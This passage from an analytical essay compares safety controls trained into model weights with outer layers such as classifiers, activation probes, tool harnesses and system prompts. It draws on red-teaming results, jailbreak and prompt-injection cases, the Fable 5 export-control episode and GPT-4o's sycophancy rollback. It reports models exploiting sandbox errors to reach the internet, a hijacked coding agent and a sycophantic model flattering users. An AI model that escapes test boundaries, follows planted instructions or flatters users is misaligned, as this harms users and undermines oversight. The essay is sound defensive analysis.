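Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the objection in the case of biological weapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, they say, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. But this reply depends on a model adding little to what a search engine offers. They were writing in March 2024, and the reply gets weaker as models get better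 at guiding practical work. It also treats certainty as the goal, though a refusal that stops some attackers may be worth having.

O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues more modestly that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this in the exceptions they make, and they criticize training as too narrow rather than useless.

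Developers can still keep the control outside the weights by running a safety classifier on the model's answers. A classifier is easier to replace than the main model, but it is also a trained model and sometimes makes mistakes. For harmful answers, therefore, moving the control outside the model does not provide a guarantee like CaMeL's.

### The cost in usefulness

Removing any permission from an agent reduces what it can do for its user. CaMeL's loss of seven points on AgentDojo is fairly small, but it is an average over a fixed set of tasks, and a product built around open-ended requests could lose far more.

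Meta describes ways to reduce the drawbacks of these controls. An agent can start a session on the open web without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems after the software cuts off its ability to communicate. A coding agent that works on a company's live systems can be limited to reading material from known authors, with human reviewers letting through harmless material that the filter has blocked. Somebody has to design each arrangement for a particular job, and a general rule of thumb offers little help with that.

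Human approval, which both Meta and CaMeL use as a fallback, has its own weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval works poorly for background processes because nobody is watching them. It hopes that other AI agents can eventually do some of the supervision. That would mean less work for people, but a check that was supposed to be reliable would again depend on a model that can make mistakes.

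### Misconfigured harnesses

A rule in code protects only the systems where it is switched on. Sophos notes that some popular agents leave their sandbox off by default. One of them is OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose documentation also warns that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". Defaults matter because the people who most need protection are often the least likely to change a setting.

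It can also be unclear whether the vendor or the customer is responsible for protection. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80 per cent of attempts after asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic maintained that the agent was working as designed. If so, customers can't expect a patch from Anthropic, and whoever sets up the agent has to provide the protection.

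AI developers make configuration errors as well. The four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet all happened in tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later searched recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found several errors in its own sandboxes that the models had used. None of these errors led to outside systems being compromised, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary in tests run inside its sandbox software. The company has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test and blocks the action before the tool call runs.

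People who favour outside controls can answer that a misconfigured network is at least an ordinary fault, which an engineer can find, correct and check, though someone has to look for it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and came across them in August 2026 only because it was gathering material for an outside evaluator. They contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

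## The case for using both, with different jobs

The largest AI developers already put safety controls both in the weights and around them. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions and also runs safeguards outside them, Google calls its protection of Gemini layered, and Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and later monitoring as separate parts of Fable 5's defences. The reason for using both is that they suit different jobs. Retraining is slow and changes every product built on a model, so the weights should carry general dispositions that a developer wants in every product for a long time. Rules that depend on the product, the customer or recent attacks should sit outside the weights, where staff can update them without changing the model.

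The email assistant would use trained judgment for open-ended requests, such as the one about the budget, and a classifier to catch wordings that have already worked against similar assistants. If both fail, code in the harness would stop a private file from reaching a stranger.

Anthropic followed this division shortly before it released Fable 5. Its reviewers had found the model too willing to give specific guidance on illegal drugs when a user seemed likely to take them anyway. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company added an instruction to the default system prompt to withhold doses, timing and combinations but still give information that could save a life in the moment. Behaviour improved significantly in Anthropic's own app, and the company wants to train the distinction into future models. Until then, customers who build on the model without that prompt don't get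 the fix. In child-safety tests with long conversations, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96 per cent of the time in the app and 88 per cent without a system prompt, although the margins of error (three and five points) just about touch.

The same reviewers thought the trained model was strongest at judging a conversation as a whole. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. The model refused the later requests because of what its earlier answers had supplied. It would be hard to write a rule in advance that catches this kind of sequence.

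### Building a safety classifier

When rules change often, developers need a control they can easily rebuild. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method on which Anthropic modelled Fable 5's classifiers. The method starts from a constitution, here a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow (unrelated to the document on Claude's character). For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed list, the classifier would block far too many harmless questions.

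A model not trained to refuse then writes requests under each heading, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software creates variants of the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker adds new examples. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection.

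The classifier that screens answers has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. At each token it therefore estimates whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens $t_{1:T}$ with the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{next}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

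The sum penalises wrong estimates at every position, and confident ones most heavily. The term $L_{\text{next}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps training stable.

If the estimate rises above a threshold $\tau$, the software cuts the answer off. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds for the two classifiers, one on requests and one on answers, and chose the combination that caught the most attacks within a limit on false positives:

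$$\max_{\tau}\ \text{TPR}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(\tau) \le \alpha$$

TPR is the share of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers catch, FPR is the share of harmless requests that they block, and $\alpha$ is the highest FPR the developer will tolerate. On one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, the researchers allowed the FPR to rise by half a percentage point.

This gives a developer two ways to patch a classifier. Moving the threshold needs no training, but it reduces missed attacks only by increasing false positives, or vice versa. Changing the constitution can reduce both, but it requires new data and retraining a small model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in August 2026 to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier.

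### Two generations of classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to break it, a practice called red teaming. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. None of the 113 reports contained one, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count.

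The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours figure comes from the prototype and the 0.38 points from the later version, though the two are often quoted together.

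In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over a real attacker: an automated grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unpatched all week.

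Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, by replaying a sample of the red teamers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one that had it, so training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Adding the classifier on requests cut the rate to 2 per cent, stopping six-sevenths of the remainder, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5 per cent, stopping three-quarters of what was left. Training looks weak by comparison. The sample favours the classifiers less than it may seem to, because people had written these prompts to get past the complete system, often by making a question so innocuous that even an unguarded model gave little away.

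In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system after further testing found attacks that exploited its split design. One classifier had checked only the request and the other only the answer. Their replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the request. This more than halved the rate of serious breaches but raised the cost by half.

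To save money, the researchers put a cheap screen in front, so that the expensive classifier reads only suspicious exchanges. In their first attempt the screen was a separate model about a third the size of the main classifier. It still accounted for 77 per cent of the cost, because it had to read everything. They replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes:

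$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion weights, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the software decides from a weighted average of their scores.

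| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic says the whole system adds roughly 1 per cent when it guards Claude Opus 4. The refusal rate improved less than the company's announcement suggests. The announcement reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 per cent, but the researchers themselves measured the older design at 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third.

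The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious breach, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. If the final system were no more robust than the older design, the expected number of breaches in that many attempts would be 3.7, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the design with two separate classifiers in sequence, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

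According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology filter has a similar structure, in which a fast model first determines whether a text is about biology and a check that uses more compute runs only if it is.

The probe also blurs the line between weights and scaffolding. A developer can add or retrain it without changing the model, but it depends on the activations of one particular model. When Anthropic wanted outsiders to test Fable 5's safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, it had to train another probe for that model. A developer that patches the weights must therefore check the probe again and may have to replace it.

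### One set of weights, two policies

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Mythos 5 lacks some of these classifiers and went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones on. If the company had trained these policies into the weights, it would have needed to train and test a separate model for each group.

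This also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about identical requests. Breaking into a network can be a crime or legitimate work for a security tester, depending on who has authorised it, and Anthropic accepts that the text of a request often can't show which it is. It therefore blocks such requests in Fable 5 and, to get the context that the model lacks, checks a customer's identity before giving them access to Mythos 5.

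For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers. High-risk dual uses, such as testing a network by breaking into it, help both attackers and defenders. Low-risk dual uses are more useful for defence, and benign uses include debugging and ordinary secure coding. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block a large part of the low-risk group and some benign requests, because Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low.

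The company calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. A simplified version shows what it is for. Suppose the classifier gives each request a score, and every harmful request scores at least $h$. A developer could set the threshold $\tau$ just below $h$, but a jailbreak that lowered the score even slightly would then let harmful requests through. If the developer sets $\tau$ well below $h$, a jailbreak has to lower the score by at least

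$$m = h - \tau$$

before anything harmful passes. A weaker jailbreak unlocks only requests from inside the margin. Anthropic puts the June 2026 bypass in this minor category. Real scores overlap, so no single $h$ separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but the trade-off is the same: a wider margin absorbs more jailbreaks and blocks more honest users.

Fable 5 can use a wide margin partly because most users still get a response after a block. Anthropic's apps send the blocked request to the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and tell the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Developers who connect to the model through their own software get a refusal with a stated reason unless they turn the fallback on, so a false positive is a bigger problem for them.

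The fallback is only as safe as the weaker model, because someone who triggers it can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would have given. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is true of the hardest ones, but on a set of short and mostly simple hacking tasks, Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Fable 5. The design withholds only the newer model's additional ability, and there is good evidence that it does so. In a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average.

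Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those runs. In a public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8 fitted with similar defences, and found two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further with Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours they had answers to individual questions about attacking software, and after about two more days they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably a whole one. Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to hold for several days against top experts, and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

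One of Fable 5's safeguards originally worked in secret. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's first description of how it would treat requests to help build rival frontier models. The company would make the model less effective at the task, for example by altering the prompt, adjusting its activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning, without notifying the user or providing a fallback. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. On 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a visible fallback instead. The change needed no new main model, which is the advantage that supporters of outer layers emphasise. For the same reason, a company can alter an outer layer without its customers knowing.

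### The arithmetic of layers

Layers are worth having because an attack must get past all of them. How much they help depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose the trained model misses a share $p$ of attacks and a classifier misses a share $q$. Let $A$ be 1 when the model misses an attack and 0 when it doesn't, and let $B$ be the same for the classifier. The probability that both miss is the average of $AB$, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of $A$ and $B$. Writing the covariance in terms of the correlation $r$ gives

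$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

If each layer misses 10 per cent, this comes to $0.01 + 0.09r$. With independent failures ($r = 0$), the two layers together miss 1 per cent of attacks. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss 5.5 per cent, and if they fail on exactly the same attacks ($r = 1$) they miss 10 per cent, so the second layer adds nothing. If an attacker sends the planted email to 500 employees, these rates correspond to about 5, 28 and 50 stolen files.

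False positives can add up across layers, because a harmless request has to pass every one. Two layers that each block 0.5 per cent of harmless requests could together block up to 1 per cent.

The formula applies only to layers that can each stop an attack alone. Fable 5's probe and the classifier behind it don't qualify, because the classifier never receives an exchange that the probe lets through. An attack succeeds if either one misses it. If their misses are independent, this happens with probability $p + q - pq$, or 19 per cent if each misses 10 per cent of attacks. A developer therefore has to make the first stage very sensitive. In the version with two separate classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the first to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second. Running the stages in sequence saves money, but the gain in robustness comes from averaging their scores.

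That gain was larger when the two scores came from different kinds of detector. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, pairing the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two external classifiers. The probe and a classifier also ranked the attempts less similarly than two classifiers did. Similarity of ranking is not the same quantity as $r$, but these results suggest that adding a different kind of detector helps more than adding another of the same kind.

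### Shared weaknesses

Critics of layering doubt that $r$ is ever close to zero in practice. Anthropic fine-tuned the classifier that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family. If two models share much of their training, a disguised request that gets past one is more likely to get past the other. Classifiers trained from the same constitution also share its omissions.

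How correlated the layers' failures are also depends on the attacker. Two layers might fail quite independently over a random collection of jailbreaks, but a determined attacker searches for attacks that get past every layer, and the correlation hardly matters for the attacks this search finds. In 2025, researchers at the safety research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute found that a pipeline of several safeguards could stop ordinary jailbreaks and still fail against an attack designed for the pipeline.

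Anthropic's stated aim for its layers is to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses it at scale. It doesn't claim that they make a breach impossible. To help detect jailbreaks, it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days and looks for attacks that spread across many requests. Monitoring after the fact can reveal weaknesses for the next patch to fix, though it can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

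A developer can also choose layers that fail for unrelated reasons. In the email assistant, a cleverly worded message may fool both the trained model and the classifier. Its wording doesn't affect the recipient check, which fails only if someone has recorded the wrong permissions or made a mistake in the code. No similar check can detect a harmful answer, so almost every layer that guards against one before the user reads it is a trained model interpreting language. The main exception is control over who gets access, which doesn't help against a customer who passes the vetting and then misuses the model.

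## How quickly a fix reaches users

The case for outer layers relies heavily on speed, since a developer can change a classifier or a rule without touching the model. But making the change is only part of the work. Someone also has to notice the flaw, find out what causes it, test the repair and get it to the copies in use. The total time a flaw stays open is

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{test}} + t_{\text{roll out}}$$

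Suppose the company with the email assistant takes 20 days to notice that files are leaking and 2 more to find out how. Retraining the model takes 5 days, testing it 5 and rolling it out 3, so the flaw stays open for 35 days. If the company could instead write, test and roll out a rule in the tool harness in one day rather than 13, the total would fall by only about a third, to 23 days, because finding and diagnosing the leak would still take 22.

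### Stage by stage

Detection depends mostly on who is looking and whether their report reaches someone who can act on it, and little on where the repair will go. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Controls outside the model can help with detection because a classifier or tool harness can log what it blocks.

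How much diagnosis a fix needs depends on where it is made. To write a rule for the harness, an engineer only has to know which action did the damage, such as sending a file to an unknown address. Changing the system prompt requires a description of the unwanted behaviour, and updating a classifier requires examples of the attack. Retraining the model also requires examples, and it works better if the developer knows what in the earlier training produced the behaviour, which can be hard to find out.

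The outer layers save the most time in building a fix. An engineer can add a sentence to a prompt or write a simple rule in an afternoon. A classifier needs new data and a training run, but on a smaller model than the one it guards.

Developers can test a harness rule quickly because it affects only the tool calls it covers. For a classifier, they have to measure missed attacks and false positives, but they don't have to recheck the quality of the answers it lets through. A new line in the system prompt can change any answer, just as new weights can, so it deserves nearly as much testing as retraining does. Developers can release a prompt change within hours largely because they aren't required to test it first, and a bad edit reaches users just as fast, as xAI found with its chatbot Grok in 2025.

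Vendors can roll out a fix quickly to anything that runs on their own servers, but the stages before rollout can still be slow. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak took about five months, although it ran on the company's own servers.

### Who misses the update

Firms that build products on a hosted model often pin a dated version, because an unannounced change could break their software. They keep the old weights, including any flaws, until they test a newer version and switch. Firms that run a copy on their own machines have to install any update themselves. Arif and colleagues write that vendors often release major versions only once or twice a year, which leaves customers using models with known safety gaps between releases.

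A vendor can put a new classifier in front of every model version it hosts, including pinned ones. A customer using a pinned version keeps the weights it tested but may start to see new refusals. Probes are harder to roll out this way because each model needs its own.

Fixes to the outer layers also fail to reach some users. A change to the default system prompt in a vendor's own app, such as Anthropic's instruction about illegal drugs, doesn't affect customers who write their own prompts. If the tool harness is a program on the user's computer, such as a coding agent, the user has to update it to get the fix.

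### GPT-4o: a prompt first, then a rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI fixed a flaw in GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, first in the system prompt and then in the weights. An update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem because of the risks to mental health.

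According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring ChatGPT's previous weights, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

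The prompt change therefore came a day or two before the full repair. OpenAI says the change was meant to relieve much of the harm, but gives no measurement of how well it worked.

Neither step required OpenAI to know why the update had made the model sycophantic. The company's early view was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

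Rolling back the weights is much faster than retraining them, but it works only if an earlier version lacks the flaw. It also discards the update's improvements, which in this case were meant to include better use of memand fresher data. The developer of the email assistant could not fix prompt injection this way, because earlier versions of the model also follow planted instructions.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before launch, since some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the automated evaluations looked good, a small group of users liked the new version, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. It has since added such tests and now treats problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch. A test that caught the flaw would have prevented users' exposure to it, while a fix after release, whether in the weights or the surrounding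 system, could only shorten that exposure.

### Fable 5: a classifier under export controls

A year later Anthropic had to repair a classifier while the US government kept Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June 2026. Within two days researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the model's safeguards. It identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

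*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Detection was very quick because a large company with direct contacts at Anthropic and in government was testing the model. Few outside researchers have such contacts.

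On Friday 12 June the government told Anthropic to act within 90 minutes. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

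Withdrawing the model was the fastest remedy in the episode. It happened less than five hours after the letter and didn't require anyone to understand the flaw, but users also lost everything else the model did.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but as Herrera and Nolan understood it, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer; Anthropic promised only to restore their access "as quickly as possible".

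During this time Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

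The controls lasted 18 days, but how long the classifier took is not known. Anthropic has not published the date on which training began or ended, and negotiation took up part of the time. The engineers had at most 18 days to build and test the classifier if they started when the controls arrived, or 21 if they started at launch.

The real figure may be much lower, because the two sides were also settling other matters, and a finished classifier could have been held back until any of these was resolved. In the announcement that the controls were over, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure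 the model's "alignment" with US interests.

Classifier repairs can also take longer when there is no emergency. Fable 5's biology classifier blocked many ordinary health questions from the start. Anthropic had deliberately set its safeguards cautiously, accepting false positives for a while. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, it released an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Those 59 days included a period when users had no access to the model at all.

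### Did Anthropic refuse a quick fix?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks also said that the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*).

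Another official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the White House had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

Anthropic disputes both the process and the need for urgency. A source close to the company told reporters that the 90-minute deadline came with no earlier warning of a national security threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* shows that the two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the government gave it only verbal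 evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this didn't justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

The company later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker lost little when Fable 5 went offline. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Sacks, however, had argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

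A third account, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that the controls came when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". It treats the severity of the flaw as unresolved and blames the lack of a standing process for judging it. With such a process, the government could choose between asking for a patch to one jailbreak, asking for a wider correction to the safeguards, limiting access to users with a verified identity, and cutting off public access entirely.

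By all these accounts, Anthropic neither repaired nor withdrew the model before the controls arrived. It may not have been able to repair the model that Friday. A company can withdraw a model in 90 minutes, and it might be able to change a classifier's threshold or edit a prompt, but it could hardly train and test a new classifier. A demand to fix or withdraw the model that quickly was therefore in practice a demand to withdraw it, at least until a repair was ready.

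How long the fix took also depended on what the government would accept. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no known technique can provide. Within three weeks, Anthropic could deliver a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, but it could not have met the stricter demand even with more time.

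### Retraining as a routine

OpenAI has tried to make retraining a regular form of patching. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This automated attacker tests each idea in a simulator and revises the attack based on the agent's simulated response before settling on a final version. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

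In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the company's chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attacks that work, OpenAI trains an updated agent against them, concentrating on those that still succeed. This produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights), and one had reached every Atlas user by 22 December 2025. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around the model. If staff see a new technique in real use, they can imitate it and put it through the same process.

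This approach saves the most time in detection, because OpenAI can find a flaw before any attacker does. Diagnosis is also easier, because each successful attack supplies an example to train on. Rollout is simple when one company controls both the model and the product. But the new weights still need training and testing, and OpenAI gives no figures for how long a full cycle takes, so the speed of this kind of retraining can't be compared with that of Anthropic's repair of its classifier.

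Still, the Atlas update weakens the idea that weights are too slow to patch. Some of the delay comes from treating each retraining as a special project. A developer that already has an automated attacker, a training pipeline and a single product to update can avoid much of that delay. The firm that rents a model for its email assistant has none of these and must wait for the developer's next version. OpenAI uses the process alongside outer safeguards and expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

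### A trained patch in a small file

The learned prefix of Arif and colleagues, a method they call safety policy patching, combines the training of a weight update with the easy delivery of a prompt. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix takes the place of 50 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers:

$$50 \times 4{,}096 = 204{,}800$$

At two bytes per number, the patch takes up around 0.4 megabytes, while the full model takes up more than 13 gigabytes.

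Arif and colleagues compared the prefix with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices inside the model. On a task to reduce toxic text, the prefix took 1.7 hours to train, about half an hour less than the larger of two LoRA versions, but it cut toxicity slightly less, by 69 per cent compared with 73 per cent for LoRA. Its main advantages come after training. The prefix file is about 200 times smaller, and it added only 2.5 per cent overhead when running the model, compared with 24 per cent for LoRA.

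Those hours don't include collecting examples or checking the result. The method also requires a safer model to imitate. The vendor needs only that model's answers, not its weights, but somebody must already have solved the problem in another model. For a newly discovered flaw, such a model may not exist.

Vendors also find flaws one after another, and these patches are hard to combine. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxic text and another against gender bias. The toxicity patch alone reduced the rate of toxic text on a set of difficult prompts from 100 to 43 per cent. The rate went back to 100 per cent when they averaged the two patches, and was 83 per cent when they kept the first patch fixed and trained a second to go with it.

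The best compromise was to train the toxicity patch further on bias, with half of the old toxicity examples mixed in. This left a toxic rate of 58 per cent and nearly eliminated the explicit gender bias. A vendor with a list of known flaws would therefore have to retrain the patch for each new flaw and retest it against all the earlier ones, which would use up much of the time the small file saves.

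### Long-term research or a few examples?

Google has questioned whether jailbreaks can be fixed this quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which Google gives as a reason to rely on the reporting tools in its products instead of running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. The benchmark RapidResponseBench was built to test this idea.

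The two positions may concern different repairs. Google's description fits making a model robust in general, which no developer has managed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are thinking of blocking attacks that people have already reported. The Fable 5 case supports their position on this narrower task, since Anthropic had a classifier against the reported technique within three weeks. Google also makes quick repairs against prompt injection by editing rules in Workspace.

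Early notice is more useful when a flaw takes a long time to fix, because the developer can at least monitor for the attack or restrict access. Google's claim about the time a full repair takes, even if right, is therefore a weak argument against a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools Google offers. They got no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button, and the form for legal complaints says that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak itself.

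Even with better reporting channels, developers could still be slow to act. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many of the large developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, coordinate repairs across companies, and publish the time to fix for each model. Compared with a handful of well-known incidents, this data would be a much better basis for comparing how quickly weights and outer layers get fixed.

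### Severity when no quick fix exists

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for deciding how urgently to treat a jailbreak. Anthropic is developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

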